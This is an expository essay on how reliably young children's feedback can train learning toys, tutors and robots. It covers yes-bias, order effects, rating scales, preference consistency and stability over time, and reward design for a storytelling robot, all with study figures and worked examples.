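Under the TAMER rule, the value of an answer drifts towards the average of the presses it receives. If a child judges correctly with probability p, a right answer gets +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so the average is

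p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Right answers receive average feedback of 0.78 for vocabulary and 0.48 for grammar, while wrong answers receive −0.78 and −0.48. Given enough rounds, even the grammar robot should therefore rank the right answers highest. But with only fifteen rounds, each of the five words gets three presses on average. The chance that all three are correct is 70 per cent at the vocabulary rate and 41 per cent at the grammar rate.

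A designer who knew these error rates could weight the two kinds of judgement differently. Suppose that a system starts with no idea whether an answer is right, and that the child is equally likely to slip on right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, a press of "correct" multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/(1 − p), which is about 8.1 for vocabulary and 2.8 for grammar. Independent presses multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each press is

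ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds that a child's judgement is right are about 2.1 for vocabulary and 1.0 for grammar, so one vocabulary judgement provides as much evidence as two grammar judgements. Two grammar judgements that agree are right 89 per cent of the time, the same as a single vocabulary judgement.

Two grammar presses disagree 38 per cent of the time, and when they do, they cancel out and the system learns nothing. A simple majority vote would need five grammar presses to be as reliable as one vocabulary press.

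All of this assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for grammar in particular. A pupil who believes "la" is masculine will make the same mistake on every noun that follows it.

The weight has no meaning for tastes, because the p in the formula is the share of judgements that match an answer key, and there is no answer key for whether a boy likes dragon stories. If he got 74 per cent of his grammar judgements right, that is no reason to give his opinion of dragons a weight of 1.0 or any other number. He can still misreport what he likes by pressing the wrong button, agreeing out of politeness or misunderstanding the question. These errors are harder to count because only he knows what he likes.

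### Trainers and their faces in a museum

A game's score may not show how accurate people's feedback is, because they may be trying to teach the system something that doesn't earn points. In the Amsterdam museum study by Li and colleagues, visitors spent up to 15 minutes training a Mario character. They quickly taught it to run to the right, which finishes a level and earns 100 points. Many then tried to teach it more ambitious things, like picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing. To do that they had to discourage the running, so the scores fell, even though their feedback may have been good for what they were trying to teach.

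Li and colleagues discarded data from 63 of their 561 participants. Five lacked a parent's consent, three had never played the game and couldn't judge the character's behaviour, one had a bad internet connection and one gave up after five minutes. The other 53 had not fully understood the instructions, had interrupted their relatives, or had got stuck and alternated rapidly between approval and disapproval. Excluding these people was sensible for an experiment, but it removed the kind of feedback that a toy would receive at home, where nobody checks whether a child has understood the instructions before the toy learns from her.

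After the training sessions, the researchers tested whether software could tell from a two-second clip of a visitor's face whether the key press in the middle of the clip was approving or disapproving. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The software was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors who had simply used the keys, and 70 per cent for those who believed that their expressions counted too. Its accuracy was 73 per cent for visitors who saw a leaderboard showing how relatives and friends were doing, and 78 per cent for those who had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces.

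In a simulation, Li and colleagues then trained the character on the predictions instead of the presses. At the three lower accuracies, it learned little better than from random feedback. When the predictions were 78 per cent accurate, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it received every press correctly.

None of these figures measures how accurate children are, because they pool six-year-olds with people in their seventies and compare faces with key presses, whether or not the presses were good judgements. They do show that reading faces adds errors to the trainer's own. If a pupil judges grammar correctly 74 per cent of the time and software reads her verdict from her face correctly 78 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, the signal that reaches the robot is right 0.74 × 0.78 + 0.26 × 0.22, or 63 per cent of the time. The average feedback on a right answer falls from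 0.48 to 0.27. The 78 per cent figure came from people who were competing with their families and, in many cases, pulling faces for the camera.

### Young children and the word "yes"

A talking toy can get feedback without buttons or a camera by asking a child what she thinks, but a yes-or-no question like "Did you like that song?" works poorly with the youngest children. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with factual questions, where they can tell a biased answer from a true one.

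In one test, an experimenter rolls a ball in front of a child and asks, "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?" The last question is nonsense. In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) asked 200 Canadian children aged 2 to 5 questions like these. The younger children tended to say "yes" whatever the question. The older ones showed no bias when they understood the question, but tended to say "no" to the nonsense questions. After a week's delay, answers shifted towards "no".

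In the first of the two experiments, the children could re-enact 95 per cent of the actions when asked, so they hadn't simply forgotten what they saw. They also rarely admitted to being unsure. The experimenter told them three times that they could say "I don't know", but they said it in only 1.6 per cent of their answers, and no two-year-old said it at all. College students said it in reply to 43 per cent of the nonsense questions, which was lower than the researchers had expected.

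*Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (Fritzley and Lee, 2003) reports similar results from four earlier experiments with questions about objects. The bias towards "yes" was consistent at age 2, mixed at 3 and absent at 4 and 5, provided that the children understood the question. However, Fritzley and colleagues cite one study that found no clear bias between the ages of 3 and 7, and another in which children aged 2 to 5 leaned towards "no".

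In *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, Okanda, Kanda and colleagues (2013) tested whether 115 Japanese children's answers depended on who asked the questions. A woman in the room, a woman on video, or a robot on video showed each child things such as a red apple and a shoe horn, and asked questions like "Is this green?" The researchers scored bias from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes").

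Three-year-olds averaged 0.35 and leaned towards "yes" in almost every condition, including with the robot. Four-year-olds averaged zero, but they leaned towards "yes" when the woman was in the room and towards "no" when either interviewer on video asked about an unfamiliar object. Okanda and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds say "yes" on impulse, whereas four-year-olds say it under social pressure from an adult. This fits earlier work by Okanda and Itakura, in which Japanese two- and three-year-olds said "yes" too often even to their own mothers, but four-year-olds in a later study did not.

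A four-year-old might therefore answer a toy more frankly than she would a researcher. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from children directly, but the evidence comes from a robot that the children had never met and saw only on a screen. A girl who sleeps with a toy bear every night and doesn't want to disappoint it could well feel more pressure from it than from a stranger.

Because of this bias, a three-year-old's "no" is stronger evidence than her "yes". Suppose, with invented figures, that she says "yes" to 95 per cent of the songs she likes and 60 per cent of the songs she doesn't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that she likes a song by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a "no" multiplies the odds that she dislikes it by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A system that accounted for the bias would give one "no" far more weight than one "yes".

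TAMER gives both answers equal weight. A song she dislikes gets +1 in 60 per cent of her answers and −1 in the other 40 per cent, so its value settles around 0.2. An untried song has a value of 0, so the bear will tend to keep singing the one she dislikes. Asking her more often doesn't help, because her answers would still average around 0.2.

The older children's habit of saying "no" to questions they don't understand causes the opposite problem. If a tutor asks a five-year-old "Shall I adjust the difficulty?", she may say "no" only because she doesn't understand the word "adjust".

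### Offering two things instead

Designers can avoid "yes" and "no" by asking a child to choose between options, which also produces the comparisons that most reward models need, but the order of the options biases very young children's answers. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children of about two to decide for a cartoon bear, with questions such as "Should Rori bring a lunchbox or a backpack to school?" Later they asked about a second bear with the options reversed. When the children answered aloud, they picked the last-named option 85.2 per cent of the time, so many of them must have made different choices for the two bears because of the word order.

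When the children answered by pointing at one of two stickers, they chose the last-named option 51.6 per cent of the time, no different from chance. Sumner and colleagues suspect that toddlers can remember only the last words they heard, and that pictures remove the need to remember them. In transcripts of parents talking to their children at home, the bias toward the last option was clear at age 2 and no longer significant at 3 and 4. But in a further experiment with three- and four-year-olds, the bias grew as the options got longer, so a toy that asks a child to choose between two long story titles may still get biased answers.

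A reward model cannot by itself separate a preference for a story from a habit of picking the last option named. If a toy always names the dragon story last and two-year-olds pick it 85.2 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives dragons a lead of about 1.75 points, which looks like a strong preference. Randomising the order would reduce that lead to roughly zero if the children had no real favourite. This is easy to do, and showing pictures takes little more effort.

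Repeating a question can lead children to change their answers. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* describes an experiment in which children made a guess and an adult then asked a neutral follow-up question. When the adult knew the answer, 14 of 22 children switched their guess, compared with 7 of 22 when the adult didn't know it either. Switching was reasonable, since someone who knows the answer and asks again may be hinting at a mistake. If a chatbot that seems to know everything asks "Are you sure you want the dragon story?", a child could easily switch too, and the chatbot could then record the new answer as a correction.

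### Smiley faces and stars

Rating scales let a child express more than approval or disapproval, but younger children mostly choose the highest ratings. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews two decades of research with the Smileyometer, a row of five faces that ends in a broad smile labelled "Brilliant". Children drew the original faces. The middle face smiles slightly because children took a straight mouth to mean bored or annoyed.

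In 2006, Read and MacFarlane had 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 or 13 rate a set of online games out of 5. More than 40 per cent of the younger group gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the older group. A learning system can't use identical scores to choose which game to offer a child next. The younger children also gave higher scores on average, 3.86 against 3.49.

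The scale is still of some use with young children, who evidently could tell products apart, at least as a group, in a later study by Read. Six- and seven-year-olds gave an average of 4.8 to a product that adults had expected them to love, and 3.5 and 3.6 to two that the adults expected to be middling. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds gave their three products 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4.

The French study had similar trouble with its scale, on which pupils tapped up to five stars. Enjoyment averaged 4.2 or 4.3 in both games, with or without the robot, and Tarakli and colleagues think scores this high may have hidden real differences. Pupils' ratings of how engaged they felt did differ in the grammar game, averaging 4.2 stars with the robot and 3.3 without. The eight-year-olds may have said they enjoyed the games out of politeness.

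A system can recover some information by comparing each rating with the same child's usual rating. If a boy gives nine stories five stars and the tenth four, he was probably unhappy with the tenth. This adjustment matters even more when a system learns from many children's ratings together, because otherwise a six-year-old's routine five counts for more than a thirteen-year-old's enthusiastic four. It doesn't help when a child gives everything the same rating.

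Practice may also help. Read and Horton praise a robot study by Leite and colleagues, who first asked children aged 4 to 10 how much they liked ice cream, how much they liked broccoli and how they felt when they stubbed a toe. These questions gave each child a reason to use both ends of the scale before the real questions began. Small details can also shift the scores. Children's ratings changed with the order in which they tried several products, and another group of researchers found that children gave fewer extreme positive ratings when they heard the questions in a woman's voice.

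Researchers have not settled whether asking children to choose between two things works better than asking them to rate each one. Zaman and colleagues reported in 2013 that a choice method called This or That outperformed smiley-face ratings with preschoolers. Read and Horton point out that the two games in that study were very similar, so it was a poor test of whether either method could detect a difference.

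An older experiment with food points slightly the other way. Leon, Couronne and colleagues (1999), in *Measuring food liking in children*, gave 169 children aged 4 to 10 five biscuits, each with a different jam. The children judged the biscuits twice by each of three methods: choosing between pairs, eliminating them one at a time, and sorting them into categories of liking. Sorting revealed differences in liking between the biscuits slightly better than the other two methods did.

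The methods also differ in what they let children express. Comparing five biscuits in pairs takes ten decisions, which is a lot for a four-year-old, and a child who hates both lemon and banana still has to pick one. A reward model trained on her choices would learn which of the two she minds less, but not that she would rather have neither. For a toy that chooses bedtime stories, a sensible compromise would be to show two pictures and a button for "something else".

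### The wording of the question

Even people who know exactly what they value may express different preferences when the interface changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, revised April 2026) demonstrates this with a simple driving game. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Subjects first learned how the game scores a delivery vehicle, which loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short drives and said which they preferred.

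One reasonable way to compare the vehicles is to count the points each collected during the clip, and another is to judge how good its decisions were, given where it could go next. A vehicle that grabs a coin while driving away from its destination might rate higher on the first standard and lower on the second. Reward-learning software has to assume one of these standards, and if it assumes the wrong one, it learns the wrong goal even from honest answers.

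The researchers kept the scoring fixed and changed only what they showed, taught and asked subjects. Showing subjects each drive's total on one of the two standards moved their choices towards that standard, although nobody told them to use it. So did teaching them how to calculate it. Rewording the question only sometimes had an effect. When subjects learned the second standard in the driving game and then had to apply it to a new game about a spaceship, the training made no significant difference, probably because they were tired.

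Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study children, and few eight-year-olds could follow the training they used, so the effects may differ considerably in size for children. Their general point that feedback, like a survey answer, depends on how the question is asked seems likely to hold at least as strongly for children who have trouble with yes-or-no questions. After a twelve-year-old finishes her fractions homework, a tutoring program could reasonably ask her "Which hint did you like?" or "Which hint helped you work it out?" She could honestly choose a different hint each time, and if the program stored both answers as "preferred", it would lose the distinction between the hint she liked and the hint that helped her.

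The paper also cites experiments in which people changed their judgements once they believed a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it what they thought it ought to do. The pupils in the French game knew they were teaching, but a child who gives a thumbs-up to a homework program may think she is being polite or closing a window. A company could test how much this matters by randomly assigning children different wordings of the feedback request and checking whether their ratings change. This would require no new sensors and no more data than the company already collects.

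## Whether children's preferences are consistent and lasting

A six-year-old can know exactly which story she wants, select it correctly, and want a different one the next day. People who call children's preferences unstable can mean any of four things. A child's choices might contradict one another within a single afternoon, she might give a different answer the next week, her tastes might change over the years, or as an adult she might wish that nobody had acted on what she wanted at six. A learning system has no consistent ranking to learn if her choices contradict one another, whereas it can learn a ranking that later goes out of date if her tastes change.

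### Choices in one sitting

*What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (2020), an article for young readers, gives the example of a child with circular preferences who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. These choices don't show which fruit she likes best.

A loop also lets whoever asks the questions decide what she eats by choosing their order. If a toy asks her to choose between two of the fruits, and then between her pick and the third, she ends up with the fruit left out of the first question. For example, if it starts with the apple and the banana, she ends up with the cherry. A child with a consistent ranking gets her favourite whatever the order of the questions.

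Economists test for loops with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which also covers choices between different amounts of things. It assumes that people prefer more of a good thing to less. Suppose a girl is offered three juices and two bags of crisps, or two juices and four bags, and picks the first. She must then also prefer her pick to two juices and three bags, which is less than the option she turned down. But from a second list, she picks two juices and three bags over four juices and two bags, which is more than her first pick. Each pick now appears better than the other. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of choices. Choices that pass the test could all have come from one fixed scale of value, as a reward model assumes they do.

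In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave this test to 31 seven-year-olds and 42 eleven-year-olds in Oregon schools, and to 55 university students. Each person received 11 lists of three to seven bundles of crisps and juice, and circled a favourite on each. They had 30 seconds per list and could change their choices afterwards. The researchers then picked one list and gave the person the bundle they had circled on it, so everybody had a reason to choose carefully.

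| | Average number of the 11 choices that broke GARP | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 4.3 | 26% |
| Eleven-year-olds | 2.1 | 62% |
| University students | 2.0 | 65% |

Random choice, with every bundle equally likely, would have produced 8.9 violations on average. The seven-year-olds' contradictions were also fairly small. The researchers estimate that these children wasted about 7 per cent of the budget behind the lists, compared with 35 per cent for random choice. Among the eleven-year-olds, scores on a state maths test were not significantly related to consistency. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26 per cent of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because more people would fail a harder test and fewer would fail an easier one.

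Someone can also pass the test without choosing what she likes. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried it on economics graduate students and staff, who knew the theory and cared more about avoiding embarrassing contradictions than about getting the snacks they wanted. Most of them picked extreme bundles, which they knew would pass. The lists always ran from the most juice to the least, so a bored seven-year-old who circled the top line every time would also have passed. A company that used consistency to decide whose feedback to trust could therefore trust children who hadn't read the options.

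In *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) looked for loops more directly by asking children aged 5 to 11 to choose between two things at a time. The choices covered toys, ways of sharing with another person, and lotteries. Many five-year-olds produced loops when choosing between toys. They knew their favourites and least favourites, and the loops were mostly among the toys in between. By 11, children's choices among toys were about as consistent as adults'.

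The pattern differed for sharing and lotteries. Children gradually learned what they liked most when choosing how to share, and what they liked least when choosing between lotteries. A child who ranks toys reliably may therefore still be unsure how she feels about risk, so a system shouldn't treat all her preferences as equally consistent.

Loops in the middle of a child's ranking hardly matter for a toy that chooses stories. The toy needs to find a story she loves and avoid the ones she hates, and a five-year-old can apparently identify both. A system that relies on her complete ranking, for example to decide which of two middling exercises to set, has a weaker basis for its decision.

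### Why children contradict themselves

Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Choice Errors in Children*, tested 676 Italian primary pupils with four pencils and four pens. Each child picked a favourite from each of the 11 possible sets of two, three or four pencils, and did the same with the pens, which some children saw first. A short nature film played between choices. The share of pupils whose choices fitted a consistent ranking rose from 14 per cent in the first year of school to 47 per cent in the fifth.

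Even 14 per cent is far better than chance. Only 24 of the 20,736 ways to answer the 11 pencil questions fit a ranking, so a child who chose at random would pass about once in 864 attempts. A child with a clear ranking can also fail because of one careless tap.

Caliari and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which each child has a fixed ranking, notices each option with a certain probability, and takes the best of those she noticed. At a school in one of the poorest parts of Naples, the estimated probability for pencils was 0.67 in the first year and 0.92 in the fifth. By this estimate, the youngest pupils overlooked any given pencil, including their favourite, about a third of the time. The model assumes the fixed ranking, so its good fit is not proof that the children had one. But it suggests that an easy way to reduce the errors is to show a young child fewer options and check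 that she has looked at them all.

At a school in a wealthier area, the first-year figure was 0.83. By the fifth year, the two schools no longer differed significantly. A company that gave less weight to inconsistent children would therefore discount six-year-olds from the poorer school most heavily, even though, under the model, their tastes are just as definite as anyone else's. Pupils who felt more strongly about the pens and pencils made fewer errors, which fits the finding about toys, so contradictions seem to be most common where a wrong guess matters least to the child.

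Practice might help too. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, gave the crisps-and-juice test to 219 people aged 6 to 18 at an American shopping mall, none of whom had traded sports cards before. About half, depending on the hour they came, also received sports cards and memorabilia worth about $25, which they could trade with dealers at a show in the mall. Seven months later the researchers invited everyone back for a second test, with chewing gum and chocolate bars.

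Only 73 people returned. Of those who had received cards, 23 out of 42 made fewer contradictions than before, compared with 12 out of 31 of the others. Some people in the second group had started trading anyway and two in the first never did, so List and Millimet also calculated limits on the effect. They estimate that trading would raise the share of people who improve by between 6.4 and 36.9 percentage points, and call the evidence robust. That seems too strong, because the limits widened to between −13 and 54 points once they allowed for chance variation in such a small sample, and nobody knows how the two thirds who stayed away would have done. The result is a reason to test whether practice in choosing makes children more consistent.

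### The same question a week later

GARP can't show whether a preference lasts. As Harbaugh and colleagues point out, choices made at different times may differ because the person's preferences have changed, which isn't irrational. A boy who picks a dragon story on Monday and a football story on Friday may have changed his mind, or he may have a steady liking for variety, and his choices alone don't show which.

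Researchers instead ask the same children the same question again. In *Do children really eat what they like?*, Keller, Shehan and colleagues (2022) had 58 children aged 4 to 6 taste eight foods and drinks and rate them on a scale of five faces, then do the same one or two weeks later. Before each session, they checked that the children could use the scale by asking them which faces matched their favourite and least favourite foods. They measured agreement between the two sessions with a number that is close to 1 when differences between children stay the same between visits, and close to 0 when a child's first rating doesn't help predict the second.

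Agreement between children's ratings on the first and second visits was 0.93 for cherry tomatoes, 0.81 for broccoli, 0.37 for crisps and 0.34 for biscuits. Agreement was low for biscuits even though their average rating barely changed, from 4.9 out of 5 on the first visit to 4.8 on the second. Nearly all the children loved biscuits both times, so their ratings hardly differed from one another, and a few children dropping from 5 to 4 was enough to lower the figure. Agreement was higher for tomatoes because children's ratings ranged across the whole scale and stayed about the same between visits.

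Keller and colleagues contrast their results with the older experiment by Leon and colleagues, in which four- and five-year-olds gave unreliable ratings of biscuits with different jams. One likely reason is that five jams on the same biscuit are much more alike than a tomato and a crisp. If so, a child will probably give a toy steady answers about whether they like scary stories at all, but not about which of two similar dragon stories is better.

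Low ratings also predicted better what the children ate. At the meal that followed, those who had rated tomatoes lower ate fewer of them, but ratings of biscuits and chicken nuggets were not significantly related to how much a child ate. Keller and colleagues suggest that children avoid what they dislike more reliably than they eat what they like. If so, a toy that remembers a child's preferences could more safely rely on her dislikes than on her likes a week later.

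Repeating a question after a week also helps with studies that last for years, because it separates real change from careless answers. If a child's errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally common,

observed correlation = correlation of her real tastes × reliability of one rating

Suppose ratings made a week apart correlate at 0.8, and children's real tastes didn't change in that week. If ratings made three years apart correlate at 0.5, the correlation of real tastes over the three years is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. A company that didn't divide by 0.8 would overestimate how much children's tastes change.

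### From one year to the next

In *Consistency of Food Preferences in Australian Children from 2 to 5 Years* (2018), mothers reported whether their children liked 48 foods at age 2 and again at age 5. For 40 of the foods, more than half the children had the same preference both times. Most of the exceptions were sugary breakfast cereals or vegetables such as spinach, mushrooms and aubergine.

However, more than half could match by chance. If 80 per cent of children like carrots at each age, 68 per cent would still match even if their later tastes were unrelated to their earlier ones (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Studies that report correlations avoid this problem. *Continuity and stability of eating behaviour traits in children* (2007) cites an American study that followed children between the ages of 3 and 12 and reported correlations of 0.74 for how much fruit and vegetables they ate and 0.66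 for dairy. But these figures measure what children ate, which may partly reflect what their parents bought rather than what the children preferred.

Broad traits can also last while particular likes change. A fussy eater, for example, may well stay fussy while the foods she refuses change. In *The Development of Appetite*, children's scores for food fussiness correlated at 0.76 between two observations, and their scores for enjoyment of food at 0.71.

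Averages can hide changes in children's preferences. *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* reports on 141 preschoolers in North Carolina who rated pictures of fruit and vegetables four times during a teaching programme. Their average liking fell only from 3.59 to 3.47 for fruit and from 2.99 to 2.90 for vegetables, although some foods became more popular and others less. For each food pictured, fewer than half the children said they had ever tasted it. Many of the early ratings were therefore guesses, and a child may have changed her rating because she had since tasted the food for the first time.

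Psychologists have the longest records for personality. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that had measured the same people more than once, and adjusted the results to an interval of about seven years. The correlation between earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the university years and about 0.74 after 50. If scores follow a bell curve, a child in the more outgoing half of her age group has a 60 per cent chance of still being there seven years later, compared with 68 per cent for a student and 77 per cent for someone over 50.

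Career interests settle at a similar age. In a 2005 review of long-term studies, Low, Yoon and colleagues found that their stability changed little through most of adolescence and then rose sharply between 18 and 22. Personality and career interests are much broader than a taste for dragons, so a toy's maker can't use these figures to predict how long that taste will last. They do suggest that a profile drawn up at nine will describe the same person poorly at sixteen, and that one drawn up at 25 will stay accurate for longer.

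### What children expect to like as adults

Preschoolers are bad at predicting how long their tastes will last, which limits what a company can learn by asking them. Lee and Atance (2016), in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children's Reasoning about Future Preferences*, repeated an experiment by Bélanger, Atance and colleagues in which children chose between two items, such as a sweet drink and coffee, or Play-Doh and crossword puzzles. The researchers asked which one the child would like best when she was all grown up, and later which one she liked best now. They counted only the pairs in which she currently preferred the children's item.

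In Lee and Atance's first study, 49 children aged 3 and 4 predicted what they or another child would like as adults. Those who answered for themselves picked the adult item only 18 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so most of them must have expected to keep liking what they already liked. Those who answered for another child, shown in a photograph, picked the adult item 63 or 64 per cent of the time. It made no difference whether the researchers described that child as very like them or not at all like them. In a second study, children again predicted better for a stranger than for themselves, but not significantly better for a friend.

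In the earlier experiment, three-year-olds usually knew what a grown-up would like today but still expected to prefer the children's items themselves when they grew up, so ignorance of adults can't be the main problem. Five-year-olds mostly gave the adult answer for themselves too. *Inhibition and cognitive flexibility are related to prediction of one's own future preferences* (Ding, Miller and Clayton, 2023), a study of 182 British and Chinese children aged 3 to 5, linked success at this task to the ability to hold back a first response and to switch between rules.

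The scoring assumes that the child will grow into a typical adult. A four-year-old who says she will always prefer Play-Doh to crosswords may be right, and many adults dislike coffee. But when four out of five answers match what the child wants now, they are clearly a poor forecast of adult preferences.

Children make the same mistake over much shorter periods. Lee and Atance describe experiments in which children ate pretzels until they were thirsty and then said what they would like the next day. They tended to choose water, although they normally preferred pretzels. If a tutoring program asks a tired five-year-old whether she wants to do more reading tomorrow, her answer will probably reflect how tired she is now.

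Adults also underestimate how much their preferences will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that adults of all ages thought their tastes and values had changed a good deal in the past ten years but would change much less in the next ten. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion". So a rule that ignored children's forecasts for underestimating change would have to ignore many adults' forecasts too.

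Even a perfect forecast of a child's later tastes wouldn't show whether she will approve, as an adult, of what people did for her. A woman of thirty can have no interest in dinosaurs and still be glad that her parents read her dinosaur stories every night when she was five. She might also love sweets and wish that somebody had rationed them when she was little. The studies of taste address only what she will want at thirty.

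### How long a system should remember

A child's preference needs to last only as long as the decision that depends on it, which is about ten minutes for a bedtime story. If a boy wants dragon stories this week, that is a good reason to read them to him this week, even if he is certain to have lost interest by spring.

A system that stores his taste for years needs to know how quickly it fades. The correlations from long-term studies can be used directly for this. If ratings vary about as much at the later age as at the earlier one, the best straight-line guess from an old rating is

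new guess = average for children his age now + r × (old rating − old average)

Here r is the correlation over the time that has passed. Suppose that at six he rated dragon stories 2 points above the average for six-year-olds. If r over one year is 0.5, the best guess at seven is 1 point above the average for seven-year-olds. If r over four years is 0.1, the guess at ten is only 0.2 points above average, and the system might as well treat him like any other ten-year-old and delete the record. (Both correlations are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones for its own product.)

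TAMER has no such rule, so a toy left in a cupboard for two years still has the preferences it learned when the boy was six. A high learning rate helps it adjust once he starts pressing again, but only for stories it still offers. If it stopped offering football stories when he was six, it may never receive feedback showing that he now loves them. To avoid this, the toy could occasionally offer something he used to reject, or ask him after a long gap whether he would like to start afresh.

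Pooled training for a model that serves all six-year-olds depends on the age group's tastes staying roughly the same from year to year. Individual children's tastes can change, because the model will have new six-year-olds to serve next year. The North Carolina averages suggest that a group's tastes can stay about the same while opinions of particular foods go up and down. Tastes in toys and television change faster than tastes in vegetables, though, so ratings of stories about this year's favourite cartoon will go out of date for everyone.

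### Weighing the child against the adult

Some decisions made in childhood do have effects that last for decades. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how a person should decide when she expects her values to change. He treats her earlier, present and later selves rather like the members of a group who have to reach a decision together, and recommends taking a weighted average of how much each of them values the outcome. With only a present and a later self, the value of an option is

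w × (its value to her now) + (1 − w) × (its value to her later)

Suppose a ten-year-old wants her tutoring program to drop Spanish. On a scale of 0 to 10, dropping it is worth 8 to her now and keeping it is worth 3, but at 25 she would value having dropped it at 2 and having kept it at 6. If both ages count equally, dropping Spanish averages 5 and keeping it averages 4.5, so the program should let her stop. If her values at 45 are the same as at 25 and all three ages count equally, dropping Spanish averages 4 and keeping it averages 5, so the program should keep teaching it.

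The example shows why the theory is hard to apply to children. A ten-year-old has most of her life ahead of her, so if every stage of life counts equally, her later selves will outweigh her present self on almost everything they care about. The weights needn't be equal, and anyone who thinks childhood has value of its own will want to give the present self more than an equal share. But Pettigrew is writing about a person who decides for herself. When a company applies his method to a child, the company chooses the weights and must guess what the child will value as an adult.

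An important objection is that the numbers may not be comparable at all. A person's choices at 25 can show that she ranks Spanish three times as far above some reference point as another option, but they can't show whether her 6 represents as much value as a ten-year-old's 6. If the adult's numbers should all be doubled, then in the version with two selves, dropping Spanish scores 6 and keeping it scores 7.5, which reverses the answer. One reply is to anchor the scales to something that probably matters about equally at both ages, such as avoiding toothache. That might be good enough when one option is far better than the other, but it can't support a decision that depends on the difference between 5 and 4.5.

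Her values at 25 may also depend on the decision. If she keeps Spanish she may come to love it, and if she drops it she may never miss it, so that either choice would look right afterwards. (The problem is worse if the program itself shapes what she comes to want.)

Most of what a toy or tutor learns from a child doesn't raise these difficulties. If a six-year-old wants a story about dragons rather than football, the choice won't matter to her at 25. Her later preferences don't favor either story, so her present wish is enough to decide, even if it is given only a little weight.

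## Whether what children reward is what helps them

A five-year-old could consistently prefer easy stories to hard ones but learn fewer new words from them. Her feedback would accurately reflect her preferences, but a robot that followed it would teach her less. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, tried to avoid this with a storytelling robot that learned from both a child's engagement and the language the child picked up.

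The children were aged 4 to 6, went to public schools around Boston, and were bilingual or still learning English. In each weekly session, the robot told a child a story from a picture book, asked her questions about it, and then invited her to retell it. Each child had six to eight sessions over about three months.

### A reward with two halves

For each sentence of a story, the robot received

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

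To score engagement, software ranked how animated the child's face was from 1 to 4, with 4 for the top quarter of her own usual range. If she answered the robot's question, her engagement score was 25 times the rank. If she didn't, the robot subtracted 5 from the rank before multiplying, which made the score negative. A girl who listened wide-eyed but said nothing therefore scored −25, lower than the 25 for a girl who answered with a blank face.

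The learning score came from the child's retelling of the story. A phrase she repeated scored 100 if it had both an unfamiliar word and grammar at or above her level, 50 if it had only one of these, and 0 if it had neither. If she repeated nothing from a sentence, that sentence scored −100.

Suppose an easy sentence delights a girl but teaches her nothing, so it scores 100 for engagement and 0 for learning. A hard sentence scores 50 for engagement and 100 for learning, because she uses its new word when she retells the story. If the reward counted only engagement, the easy sentence would score higher, by 100 to 50. With equal weights, the hard sentence scores higher, by 75 to 50, and it does so whenever engagement has less than two thirds of the weight.

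The hard sentence earns its 100 only if she repeats some of it. If she does so with probability s, its average reward is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (100s − 100(1 − s)) = 100s − 25

The easy sentence is worth 50 if she always manages to repeat it, so the hard one is better only when s is above 75 per cent. Park and colleagues included engagement to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest story, but the −100 penalty already discourages stories that are far too hard for her.

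The researchers planted 25 words that few children of this age know, such as "donned" and "clamor", in four of the stories. In a test afterwards, children heard each word and picked one of four pictures, so a child who guessed would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. The 22 children whose robot had adapted to them were wrong 51 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for 22 children whose robot followed a fixed series of books and 75 per cent for 23 children who had no robot. If children guessed whenever they didn't know a word, children in the first group learned about eight of the words, those in the second about five, and those in the third none.

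The difference between the two robots was statistically significant, but the study can't show which half of the reward produced it, because no group had a robot that learned from engagement alone or from retellings alone. The adaptive robot also kept a list of the words each child had used, and a simple rule that gave the child a harder book whenever her retelling improved might have worked just as well. After eight sessions the robot's value estimates were still changing, because it had tried each of its 120 combinations of situation and sentence type fewer than four times on average.

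Children with the adaptive robot leaned forward more during the stories, and wrist sensors detected more of the sweating that goes with attention or excitement. But their wrist readings were already higher during the opening chat, which was the same for both groups. The higher readings might reflect eagerness for the coming story, or just a difference between the groups.

### Learning from faces, and learning from an adult

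The same laboratory at MIT had earlier tried a reward with no learning in it. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, describe the preschool tutor that took its reward from children's faces:

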